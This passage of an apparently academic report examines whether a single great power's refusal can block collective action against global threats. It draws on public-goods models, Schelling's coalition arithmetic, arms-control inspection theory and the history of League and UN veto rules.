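The two explanations predict different things when a weapon becomes more useful. If stigma is strong, restraint should survive, but after 2022 it survived only in part. In late 2024 the United States promised Ukraine anti-personnel mines as a "limited exception" to its policy. A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the Biden administration's restrictions with an interim Pentagon policy (Department of War, 2025) that removed all geographic limits on mines and let regional commanders authorise their use.

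Yet the same policy still rules out using "persistent" mines, which can stay live indefinitely. American mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, a stricter standard in some respects than the rules the United States has accepted under the 1980 convention. This could be seen as a remnant of the stigma. Bower is warier and suggests that some non-members use alternative legal structures to get around the ban. The Pentagon's argument fits that description well. The Pentagon cites the older rules, which allow self-destructing mines, and so rejects the idea that all anti-personnel mines are unacceptable.

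On this evidence, stigma discourages governments from using a weapon, but they use it anyway once they want it badly enough. Nuclear-armed states see their arsenals as a guarantee of survival, so it would take a far stronger stigma than the one on mines to influence them. The objection has less force against the direct effects of the mine ban, because its members destroyed 55 million mines regardless of how much the great powers valued the weapon.

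### Does a group need unanimity?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but an organisation that declares an emergency in the name of all its members may override some of them. The political scientists James Sperling and Mark Webber call this kind of declaration collective securitization, and in their account the members are the audience that has to accept the threat and agree on the response. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, argues that such a securitization can be just, meaning morally permissible, even when most members disagree.

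Floyd takes the case for consent seriously. If the members declare the emergency together, their agreement is the best sign that the group is sincere, and open debate should also catch mistakes. EU law also requires unanimity for most decisions on foreign and security policy. But a sincere majority can still be wrong. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, every EU member backed France's request for help under the Union's mutual defence clause. Floyd still thinks the military response was unjustified, because it was likely to cause more terrorism. The law determines what an organisation may legally do, which is a separate question from what is right. The EU already decides many matters by a qualified majority of 55 percent of members representing 65 percent of the population.

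Floyd's examples also show that dissent within an organization sometimes blocks action and sometimes does not. The EU pressed on with climate policy over the objections of many eastern members, and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, treated terrorism as a security threat although Indonesia and Malaysia disagreed with its approach. But France and Germany kept NATO from acting against Saddam Hussein, and Germany kept the EU from imposing a no-fly zone over Libya. In both cases, the states that wanted to act did so elsewhere. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq without NATO, and several EU members bombed Libya through NATO. Acting outside a blocked forum therefore does not guarantee a good cause or a good result, and Floyd counts the chaos that followed in Libya against the states that intervened.

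Her argument concerns what a group is entitled to do, which may be more than it is able to do. However, another of her conditions is that a just securitization must have a reasonable chance of success. On her account, a great power's dissent does not by itself make emergency action wrong, but if its refusal means that the action cannot work, the other states have no justification for taking it.

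## The view that it depends on the kind of threat

On this view, whether one great power's refusal can defeat collective action depends largely on how the efforts of different states combine. A country that won't vaccinate can keep a disease circulating and so endanger every other country, but a refusal to help deflect an asteroid may make no difference.

The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, and sometimes only the largest. The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to relations between states, first in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and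 then in a book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The book adds a chapter on mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do.

### Four ways that efforts combine

Suppose five equally capable powers face a common danger. Let x be one state's effort, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full effort), and X the protection everyone gets. For mutual restraint, let k be the number of states that restrain themselves, b the benefit each one's restraint brings to every state, and c what a state gives up by restraining itself.

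| How efforts combine | Example | Formula | All five act | One refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Eradicating a disease | X = min(x₁, …, x₅) | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | Deflecting an asteroid | X = max(x₁, …, x₅) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | Cutting emissions | X = x₁ + … + x₅ | 5 | 4 |
| Mutual restraint | Giving up a weapon | Net gain = bk − c with restraint, bk without, where b < c < 5b | 5b − c each | 4b − c for the four, 4b for the refuser |

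The first three formulas describe how much protection the states produce. The fourth describes what each state gains or loses by taking part, and it can apply to emissions as well as to weapons.

Eradication is a weakest-link problem. A disease that survives in one country can spread back to the others, so the least effort made by any state sets the result for all. Hirshleifer observed that under this minimum rule each individual "has a veto on the total". This resembles the theory of the single blocking power, but every state has the veto, however small. The last natural outbreak of smallpox ended in Somalia in 1977, when Somalia still had a government that could help to isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. That government fell in 1991, and in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett doubts that the world could have eradicated smallpox in the years afterwards.

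States have little reason to use this veto, though. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one usually gains a great deal by doing the same, since it too can then stop vaccinating. Barrett puts the extra cost of eradicating smallpox at about $100 million over roughly ten years, and the benefit at about $1.35 billion every year afterwards. Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory study, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), similarly found the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. So although a single refusal does the most damage under the minimum rule, states also have the least self-interested reason to refuse there. Civil war and weak health services therefore threaten eradication campaigns more than a hostile great power does.

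Deflecting an asteroid follows the maximum rule, since one successful mission protects everyone. Barrett argues that a single country would pay for the mission if it had to, because it would stand to lose far more than the mission cost. If a project costs more than any one state would gain, several states need to share the bill, as European governments did when they set up the physics laboratory CERN under a 1953 treaty. If one state refuses, the others have to pay more, but the project may still go ahead. The maximum rule assumes that a state that refuses to take part does not interfere, so it does not cover a great power that shoots down the deflecting spacecraft.

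With emissions, if one of five equal states refuses to act, four-fifths of the protection remains. This is reassuring only if partial protection is worth having. If each state can contribute at most 1 and avoiding a disaster takes a total of 4.5, then four full efforts fail, and one refusal has much the same effect as it would if protection depended on the smallest effort.

Mutual restraint is the case closest to arms control, and its best-known illustration comes from professional hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with players who went without helmets even after a stick had pierced the skull of Teddy Green, a Boston player. Many believed that a helmet would slow them down and put them at a disadvantage. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear one, that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind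 if the league made them all do it. States in an arms race are in a similar position, but no authority above them can impose a rule on them all.

### The smallest viable coalition

Schelling's paper is about groups in which everyone faces the same either-or choice, such as whether to accept a limit on whaling. Each member is better off ignoring the limit whatever the others do, but all are better off if everyone accepts it than if nobody does. Schelling asks how large the smallest viable coalition is, meaning the fewest members who must accept the limit to gain from it even if everyone else ignores it.

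Suppose each participant gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of 2.5. If k states take part, each participant nets k − 2.5. A state acting alone loses 1.5, two acting together lose 0.5 each, and three gain 0.5 each, so three is the smallest viable coalition.

If all five powers take part, each nets 2.5. If one refuses, the other four net 1.5 each, while the refuser gets a benefit of 4 and contributes nothing. The four may well resent this, but they are still better off than with no agreement. A second refusal would still leave the remaining three slightly ahead, but a third would make the effort pointless. A theorist who says that one refusal must end collective action therefore has to explain why the four would give up a gain of 1.5 each.

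### The refuser's advantage

The best explanation is that the refuser gets more than a free ride, because a state that keeps a weapon after its rivals have given theirs up can threaten them with it. Let L be each participant's loss from this advantage. The four now net 1.5 − L each, so they gain from the agreement only if L is below 1.5. At L = 2 they each lose 0.5 and would do better to keep their weapons.

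The refuser's missing share lowers each participant's payoff by exactly 1, which is not enough to make the agreement a bad deal, but L has no upper limit. A great power may therefore block an agreement more through other states' fear of its advantage than by withholding its contribution. This also explains why great powers matter more than other states. If a small country with a backward army refuses to give up a weapon, L may be close to zero for everyone except its neighbours.

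L also depends on what governments believe. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that the refuser will use its advantage to win a war, and count defeat as a loss of 20. The expected loss is 2, so the agreement fails even though they think defeat is unlikely. Sears's theory fits here, because a government that thinks mainly about its rival will estimate L higher than one that thinks mainly about the common danger. On this reading, a state can sometimes save an agreement without winning over the refuser, by building defences or promising to protect the other states so that they are less afraid.

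The loss may differ between participants. Suppose that two of the four border the refuser and face a loss of 2, while the other two are far away and face none. The neighbours leave. With only two participants left, the distant pair now net 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each, so they leave too. The Mine Ban Treaty did not unravel in this way when Russia's neighbours left, probably because much of its benefit is local. A country that clears its own minefields benefits whatever Finland or Poland decides.

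### Holding the coalition together

Members are tempted to leave the coalition even if they do not fear the refuser. Among the same four participants, without L, a member that quits saves its cost of 2.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 that its own effort brought it, so its net gain rises from 1.5 to 3. The other three have the same incentive, and if all four quit, everyone ends up with nothing. Schelling notes that groups in this position need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision-maker or some way of making each member's choice conditional on the others'.

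States can make their promises conditional by agreeing that a treaty takes effect only when enough of them have joined. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) work through a model of this kind that Barrett published in 2016. With the cost of taking part set at 1 and the benefit to each state at b, members act only if their number reaches the smallest whole number above 1/b. The example here has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2.5, which is equivalent to a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 1. Since 1/0.4 is 2.5, the treaty needs three members.

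The model predicts that exactly three of the five states will join, gaining 0.5 each. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop, so the leaver's gain would fall to zero. The two states outside gain 3 each and have no reason to join. The members therefore gain less than the outsiders, and the total gain is 7.5, compared with 12.5 under full participation. But cooperation still happens if any one or two powers refuse to join.

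The negotiators could try for more by setting the threshold at four. But if one of the four then left, the other three would still gain by carrying on, so a state thinking of leaving has little reason to believe that they would stop. A threshold of five has the same weakness, and if states did take it seriously, it would give each of them a veto. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods explains that a threat has to be severe enough to change a state's mind and credible, meaning that those who make it would be better off carrying it out. The United States and Canada can meet both conditions when they agree to clean up the Great Lakes, since neither wants to go on paying if the other stops. The conditions are harder to meet with many members, because stopping the whole effort to punish one deserter mostly hurts the others.

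Trade penalties can be aimed at the deserter alone. In the example, a state outside the coalition would lose 1.5 by joining, so the threat of losing more than 1.5 in trade should persuade it to join. Barrett's favourite case is the treaty on the ozone layer, but he also describes a case in which penalties achieved much less. The members of the Atlantic tuna convention limited their catches and restricted trade with countries that ignored the limits. Their willingness to do this made the threat credible, but it was seldom severe, because the convention had only about 35 members in 2006 and a country could sell its fish to the rest of the world or at home. Great powers typically have large home markets, so trade penalties are likely to be weakest against the states whose refusal matters most, unless those states depend on foreign customers or suppliers for the product.

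Negotiators can sometimes choose a rule that changes the incentives. Oil tankers used to carry ballast water in their empty oil tanks and flush the oily water into the sea. From the 1920s, governments tried to limit how much oil ships could release, but they had no good way to enforce the limits, and anyone who refused to comply saved money at everyone else's expense. In the 1970s they agreed instead to require separate ballast tanks, which port inspectors can see. Ports could turn away ships without them, so each new port that enforced the rule gave shipowners another reason to comply. By November 2003 the treaty covered almost 97 percent of the world's tonnage, and Barrett calls compliance with the equipment standard perfect. Few weapons need access to foreign ports, so the lesson applies better to civilian technologies.

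### Larger refusers, and refusers that expand

The example has so far treated the powers as equal, but real great powers are not. Schelling allows for inequality by counting a state with double weight as a coalition of two, provided that it is also twice as sensitive to what others do. The example can therefore keep its total of five units of weight while giving the refuser more than one of them.

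A refuser may also undo some of what the participants achieve. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with a whale hunt. Shipowners who pay for a lighthouse lose nothing when others steer by it for free. Whalers who limit their catch, however, leave more whales for those who don't, and if enough others hunt without limit, no group of whalers can gain by restraining itself. Barrett finds the same pattern in polluting industries, which may move to countries outside an agreement as members' costs rise. Suppose the refuser replaces some fraction of what the participants give up.

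| The refuser | Net gain to each participant, per unit of weight |
|---|---|
| Holds one unit of the five and stands still | 1.5 |
| Holds two units | 0.5 |
| Holds three units | −0.5 |
| Holds one unit and replaces a quarter of what the others give up | 0.5 |
| Holds one unit and replaces half | −0.5 |

A state with three of the five units can block action just by staying out, because the remaining two units are too few for a viable coalition. A state with one unit can block action by expanding, if it replaces more than three-eighths of what the others give up. Size and expansion can also block action together when neither would be enough alone. For example, if a refuser with two units replaces a quarter of what the others give up, each of the others loses 0.25 (3 × 0.75 − 2.5 = −0.25). Any fear of the refuser's advantage would further discourage them from acting.

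Researchers can therefore test the claim about great powers, at least roughly, by asking for each threat how much of the activity the refusing state controls, how fast it could expand that activity, and what it could do to other states with its lead. A state that scores low on all three has little power to keep a danger going, even if it is a great power.

### How the problem changes as a technology ages

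The numbers in the example are fixed, but in practice they change as a technology spreads. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that these changes make good regulation difficult at every stage.

Early in a technology's development, governments are uncertain what it will do, whether it will work and whether anyone will make money from it, so they disagree about the benefits and drawbacks of limiting it. The few states with most of the capacity to develop it also prefer weaker rules, because they expect to enjoy the benefits while others share the risks. For instance, nuclear-armed states tend to oppose disarmament, and states with strong cyberwarfare forces are less keen on controls than states without them. The usual result is non-binding guidelines and declarations.

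Both problems ease with time, as knowledge improves and other countries catch up. But by then it is hard to change course, as in the Collingridge dilemma, which Rendall applies to the atomic bomb. Rabitz calls this sociotechnical lock-in and adds that the weak early rules get locked in too. When states agree on binding law, they tend to write the old guidelines into it.

Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the redesign of living things by genetic engineering. Most of the research takes place in China and a few industrialised countries. Poorer countries want either a share of the technology or protection from its risks, and the United States has avoided international rules that would weaken its companies' patents or subject the companies to burdensome risk assessments. The international rules so far are mostly non-binding, such as the World Health Organization's guidance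 on genetically modified mosquitoes.

Nuclear power illustrates the late stage. Within about a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states had adopted two conventions, but these covered reporting accidents and helping afterwards, not the tough new safety rules that might have been expected. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety turned existing technical standards into binding law but left reporting and review weak, and complaints about transparency continued after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

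In the five-power example, when a technology is new, a single state may hold three of the five units and can block a limit by staying out. Its share later shrinks, which ought to weaken its veto, but lock-in means that every state gives up more by accepting a limit. If the amount each gives up rises from 2.5 to 4.5, five participants net only 0.5 each and four would lose 0.5 each, so the smallest viable coalition now includes all five. Any of the five can then block a limit, so persuading the original leader, which might have been enough at the start, is no longer sufficient.

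Rabitz's evidence is only suggestive. Both cases rest on a comparison with the rules states would have written without lock-in or without early disagreement, and we can't know what those rules would have been. Governments might have resisted foreign oversight of their reactors in 1994 simply because they disliked it. They had also resisted it in the 1950s, when they had a much smaller industry to protect. Early uncertainty could also help in some cases, because a government that doesn't yet know whether it will lead or lag may accept a limit that it would reject once it was ahead.

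Barrett holds that differences among countries make public goods easier to supply, whereas Rabitz holds that unequal capacities make technology harder to regulate. The two claims mostly apply to different situations. Barrett's concerns countries that gain a lot from an agreement and can pay those that gain little. In the example, the refuser would lose 1.5 by joining the other four, but each of them would gain 1. If each paid it 0.4, or 1.6 in all, all five would be better off. Rabitz accepts that such a deal can work if states trade concessions on unrelated issues, but doubts that suitable trades will always be available. That doubt seems justified for weapons, because a government that thinks it needs a weapon to survive won't give it up for a tariff cut. Paying one state also gives the next a reason to refuse until it is paid too.

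### Threats that fit more than one kind

Real threats rarely follow one formula. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem for the countries that still had the disease. Its funding depended on the sum of contributions, and rich governments were slow to give voluntarily, though World Health Assembly votes obliged them to provide about a third of the roughly $100 million in outside aid. Developing a vaccine follows the maximum rule, since one good vaccine serves everyone. If a great power had refused to pay for the campaign, others could have replaced the money, but they could not have made up for a poor country that refused to let vaccinators in.

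Nuclear weapons are a more mixed case. If the goal is to reduce the risk of an accidental launch, every warhead that a state dismantles helps a little, and the efforts add up. If the goal is a world without nuclear weapons, the minimum rule applies, because one remaining arsenal defeats it. As long as the owners are rivals, each also has to consider what the others could do with an advantage. If Russia refused to dismantle its warheads, the first goal would still be partly achievable, but the second would be out of reach. Rabitz argues more generally that most negotiations over technology combine shared gains with gains that one side can make only at another's expense.

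States also disagree about whether there is a common benefit. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, accepts Barrett's analysis of diseases and pollution but thinks Barrett goes too far in treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Many people have no opinion on these technologies, and some want them. Anomaly distinguishes outcomes that people want from outcomes that some moral theory says they should want. A state that stays out of a ban it secretly welcomes is a free rider, and other states can offer it money or threaten its trade. A state that sees no benefit in the ban refuses because it disagrees about the facts or about values, and its benefit is zero or less instead of the 1 that the example assigns to every state.

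Governments also have an interest in how others classify a danger. A government that wants to keep a weapon can call the danger a weakest-link problem, in which its own restraint is useless until every rival joins. Its critics can argue that the outcome depends on the sum of all states' efforts, so every state should contribute now. Doctors could determine which description fit smallpox by studying how the disease spread. Classifying the danger from a new technology is much harder, because the uncertainty that Rabitz describes extends to how the danger works. Rabitz expects artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons to be difficult for this reason, and because so few countries lead the research.

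## The view that a lone refusal is seldom the real cause of failure

Blame for inaction is rarely as clear in real negotiations as in the five-power example, where four states are willing to act and one is not. A government may publicly support a measure it privately dreads, or support it only on terms that no rival could accept. When talks collapse, the state that said no takes the blame, even if the others would have found their own reasons to stop.

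Several scholars attribute failure mainly to causes other than one power's refusal. They disagree about whether the main obstacle is bad timing, the dangers of inspection, how governments think about the future or how nuclear states think about themselves. Each of these can affect several great powers at once, so persuading the one that refused might have changed little.

### Late agreement and distant costs

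Rendall's lock-in argument applies even when no government is hostile. Honest disagreement among well-meaning governments can waste the early years, when a technology is still easy to control, just as a hostile great power can.

Later governments could still remove the technology, though with some sacrifice. Rendall thinks they seldom will, because nuclear deterrence is a "front-loaded good", with benefits that come early and harms that mostly come late. If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), in *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, set p at 1 percent and get 63.4 percent over a century. Over a five-year term of office, the chance is only 4.9 percent. A president who thinks that disarming would make a major conventional war much likelier may decide to keep the bomb,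 and the next president faces the same choice with the same numbers. At that annual risk, a series of such decisions makes nuclear war likely within a century, even if each decision is defensible.

The result depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the annual risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the total risk over all future time is only about 5 percent. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find both a constant risk and a steadily falling one implausible, since the danger has risen and fallen in waves. Rendall's argument allows the risk to vary but requires that it never dwindle away.

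Rendall expects the same trap with climate engineering. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet while they go on burning fossil fuels. If a war or a pandemic later stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar. Such an interruption would be unlikely in any given year, so no government would feel much pressure to stop relying on the spraying.

The argument depends more on great-power rivalry than it seems to. The bomb benefits people now by protecting them against other armed states, and without a rival there would be little benefit to weigh against the risk. Rendall builds on Sears, though the lock-in argument implies that a government might keep its weapons even when its rival is willing to talk. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall concludes that if deterrence works as well as its supporters hope, it exploits later generations,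 and that states without the bomb should not get it.

### The dangers of inspection

Two rivals in an arms race could both spend less and keep the same balance, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat the inspected state in a war. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, insufficient because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

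Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out a factor that discounts future gains, the first state will honour a deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors catch a round that has not succeeded. S is how much more the two sides together get from the deal than from its collapse. G is how much more the cheater gets from new weapons than from being caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left-hand side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

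Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The temptation is 4 and the expected penalty is 1 + 9τ, so τ, the level of inspection, must be at least a third. But τ can also be too high, because at some level of access the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned, than to keep the deal. If that happens when τ reaches 0.5, any level of inspection between a third and a half will work. If it happens at 0.25, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one and neither objects to the limit the deal would set.

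Between the world wars, Britain was the visible obstacle to limits on armies and air forces. France would not accept such limits without inspections, which Britain resisted. The Admiralty explained in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had also guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. But American officials had also concluded that inspections "would lose us more by the information we might give out", and they worried about what Japan might learn of the defences of the Philippines. If Britain had given way, the United States might well have refused instead.

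The same thing happened in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors study stealth technology and radar. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators narrowed the inspections. The United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides then signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles of this class.

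Coe and Vaynman credit the new inspection plan and a change of mind among Soviet political leaders, who decided that the military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. Sears could cite that change as an example of leaders' beliefs affecting the outcome. The case doesn't show how much the sensor would have achieved under different Soviet leaders.

Their third case, Iraq, was not a great power, but it shows how easily outsiders misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. It mainly resisted inspections of the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and of the security office that had concealed the weapons, which also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that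 he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not endangered Saddam. That seems too confident, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and some in Washington may have wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

The rivalries in the three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but that figure is little help in estimating how much of the arming better inspections could have prevented. The theory also explains less about threats such as climate change, where governments can learn a lot about one another's emissions without entering a military base.

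The reason for a great power's refusal matters because it affects what could have helped. A British government with more sympathy for humanity would still have had empty stockpiles to hide, and so the same reason to refuse. This is true even if, as a defender of Sears might argue, Britain's refusal was still what blocked collective action.

### The assumption of an endless future

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* describes officials as "eternalizing" a danger, an idea that draws on a longer argument about sovereignty in Uchaev and Kvartalnov's earlier article. States claim to be independent of one another, and that claim is easiest to defend if they share no fate that would require them to act together. In medieval Europe, belief in the approaching end of the world helped justify empires that claimed authority over everyone. The sovereign state developed in opposition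 to this belief, and the rulers of absolutist France and early modern England banned apocalyptic prophecy. Nuclear weapons make a common end possible again. A government that fully accepted this would have to accept limits on its sovereignty, so governments look for ways to believe that the weapons are compatible with an endless future.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov find three ways of playing down the danger of nuclear war. One is to deny that it would be so terrible, as the American strategist Herman Kahn did. Another is to expect technology to provide protection, such as the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. The third is to appeal to religion. In 2018 Vladimir Putin said that Russians killed in a nuclear attack would go to paradise as martyrs, while the attackers would simply perish. Uchaev and Kvartalnov read this mainly as a restatement of deterrence, but they note that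 belief in an afterlife helps some Russian officers and clergy justify using nuclear weapons.

Conversely, they expect people who stress the possible end of humanity to want to limit sovereignty. The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto did both. The campaigners behind the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons talk more about law and human suffering, and their treaty creates no authority that could force a state to comply.

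Uchaev and Kvartalnov call this an initial test, and it is a weak one. Reagan may have wanted a missile shield simply because it would protect Americans. The link between ideas of time and forms of government is also loose, since imperial China and ancient Egypt assumed an endless future without being part of a system of sovereign states. The biggest difficulty is that sovereignty has been present throughout. It may help explain why attempts to protect humanity so often struggle, but it can't explain why the same states agreed about the ozone layer and not about nuclear weapons.

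### Deterrence as an identity

Lewis-Jones finds it puzzling that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", yet their countries, like the other nuclear powers, kept relying on the threat of one. Lewis-Jones argues that if deterrence risks a state's survival, survival cannot be the state's real goal.

The proposed answer is that states need a stable identity, which they maintain through routines such as deterrence. Lewis-Jones takes the point about routines from the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, who argues that even a dangerous conflict can serve this need. For example, the United States long defined itself against the Soviet Union. NATO has said it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. On this account, an enemy's offer to disarm is unsettling because a state that accepted it would give up its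 weapons and also lose the enemy it defines itself against.

The first step of the argument needs more support. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation is still trying to survive, and leaders may sincerely believe that giving up deterrence would be riskier than keeping it. Showing that identity matters would require an example of a state that kept its weapons after the military reason for them had gone. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, when apartheid, the war in Angola and the Cold War were all ending, so a change in either identity or military need could explain the decision.

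Lewis-Jones is nonetheless fairly hopeful. Threatening to kill millions of civilians contradicts what liberal states believe about themselves, and giving up the threat would resolve the contradiction. If so, campaigners might achieve more by appealing to a country's self-image than by repeating how dangerous the weapons are.

### How to tell whether a refusal was decisive

A refusal was decisive if the measure would have succeeded without it. One can test this by imagining that the refusing state had agreed and asking what other obstacles remained. If Britain had accepted inspections in 1932, would the United States have allowed them in the Philippines? If every government had signed, could anyone have detected cheating? The answers are always partly guesswork, but they are more reliable when they rest on what officials wrote before the talks failed.

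Imagining what would have happened without a refusal can also mislead. If Britain and the United States would each have refused, and either refusal was enough to end the talks, then the talks would have failed even without one of the refusals. Neither was decisive, but it would be wrong to conclude that the refusals did no harm. For the same reason, the rival explanations don't disprove the claim that one great power's refusal is *enough* to cause failure. They show that in many cases something else would have caused the failure anyway.

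It also helps to check whether other states are hiding behind the refuser. A government that dislikes a proposal can safely vote for it if it knows that another state will block it. Its private instructions to its negotiators may reveal its opposition, as may its behaviour if the refuser changes position. The United States retreated from its proposal for inspections at any time and in any place, which shows that a public proposal may reveal little about what a government would accept.

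Diplomats sometimes expect a great power to refuse, so they propose nothing, or propose something weak enough for it to accept, and the refusal never happens. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that much of the debate about arms control concerns how to verify an agreement safely, and examines the earlier question of why adversaries negotiate at all. Proposals can also be missing for reasons other than fear of a refusal. American officials ruled out limits on land forces at the start of the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, apparently because they thought such limits unworkable.

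Historians overrate the lone refusal when other states object too but let one state refuse for them, because only one objection is visible. They underrate it when states expect a refusal and so make no proposal, which leaves no failure to record. They also underrate it when states weaken a proposal to avoid a refusal, because the result is recorded as a success that every great power supported.

Suppose the record contains ten failures in which a great power was the only state to refuse openly. In four of them, other states would also have refused, so only six refusals were decisive. But suppose also that nobody proposed five other good measures because one great power was sure to reject them. The total lost to a single power's opposition is then eleven, close to the ten found by simply counting open refusals. The errors may not cancel out like this in practice. States should hide behind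 another's refusal most often when a measure would hurt many of them, while good measures should go unproposed most often when one power's hostility is well known.

### Whether states should declare an emergency for humanity

This report has so far treated failure as the absence of a good outcome. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a critical essay on Sears's work, doubt that securing humanity is clearly a good aim. If they are right, a great power that blocks such a declaration may sometimes benefit everyone.

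Hobson and Corry ask who gets to define "humanity". People who claimed to speak for it have often excluded others, for example by classing them as savages. Treating everyone as a single endangered species also hides that some countries create far more of the danger and others suffer more from it. Hobson and Corry distinguish threats from risks. An emergency against a threat can end, because the threat is direct and close, but a risk is only the possibility of future harm, and there is no limit to the measures that might reduce it. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on dangerous inventions leads, in their view, to surveillance of the whole planet. They fear that emergency powers designed for states would pass to a "global security elite" that served the strongest countries. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions whether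 survival should be the goal of nuclear politics at all, now that states pursue it by threatening total annihilation.

The best reply is that protecting humanity need not mean giving anyone emergency powers. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, whose work Lewis-Jones discusses, proposes deep arms control that states verify among themselves, without a world state. Deudney argues that all governments want to survive and are far more likely to accept mutual reductions than to create a central body with decisive military power. Such an arrangement would take power away from the states Hobson and Corry distrust most.

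Inspection works well for nuclear warheads, which belong to a few governments. It works less well for dangers that could come from any laboratory, because inspectors would have to watch many people who have done nothing wrong. Surveillance is a serious worry in those cases, and a government that refuses may have a good reason as well as a selfish one.

### Where the four views part

The views differ on four questions that the historical cases can help to answer.

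| Question | One refusal is enough | Willing states can act | It depends on the threat | Refusal is seldom the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the block legal or material? | Mainly material | Often legal, so states can change the forum | Material, and larger for some threats than others | Often neither, since other states face the same obstacle |
| Was one refusal decisive? | Usually | Seldom for the treaty itself | Only if the rest were too few or too exposed | Seldom |
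| Do agreements work with a great power outside? | No | Yes, though slowly | Yes, if the members still gain | Perhaps, if the members can solve their own problems |
| Can resistance be changed? | Yes, if the refuser comes to fear the common danger more than its rivals | Yes, through stigma | Yes, through payments, penalties or better rules | Yes, but it may take new inspection methods or a new identity |

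The most useful cases for testing this view are those in which the refusing power changed its mind. If the others then went ahead, its refusal had probably mattered. If they found new objections, they had probably been using its refusal to hide their own reluctance.

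## Voting rules, vetoes and the autonomous weapons talks

States can hide behind one another's refusals most easily when the rules let a single objection stop a decision. Such rules are older than the United Nations. In 1907, at the second peace conference in The Hague, delegates debated a draft treaty that would have required its members to take certain legal disputes to arbitration. In committee, 32 of the 44 states voted for it, nine voted against and three abstained. Germany led the opposition, which also included Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Switzerland and Turkey. By custom the conference adopted only what almost everyone accepted, so a majority of more than three to one was not enough, and the final act endorsed compulsory arbitration only in principle.

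This is a poor example of one great power stopping the rest, although Germany got most of the blame. Austria-Hungary also voted no, and Italy and Japan abstained. The draft was weak, since in most disputes a state could escape arbitration by declaring that its honour, independence or vital interests were at stake. American ratification was doubtful because the US Senate had insisted in 1905 on keeping a say over each case that went to arbitration. The 32 could legally have signed a treaty among themselves, and their choice to respect the custom instead gave Germany's objection much of its force.

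### The Security Council veto

After the First World War, the League of Nations turned the custom into law with a Covenant that required every member present to agree to most decisions of substance. In October 1931, after Japan invaded Manchuria, the League's Council voted 13 to 1 to ask Japan to withdraw its troops, but the resolution had no legal force because Japan voted against it. In February 1933 the Assembly acted under a different article, which did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute, and adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. Japan then left the League. It kept Manchuria even without a veto, because no other power was willing to fight its army.

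The founders of the United Nations dropped the requirement that every member agree but kept a veto for the states they expected to do the fighting. Under Article 27 of the Charter, Security Council decisions on anything except procedure need nine of the 15 votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. A party to a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but a permanent member may veto the use of force or sanctions against itself.

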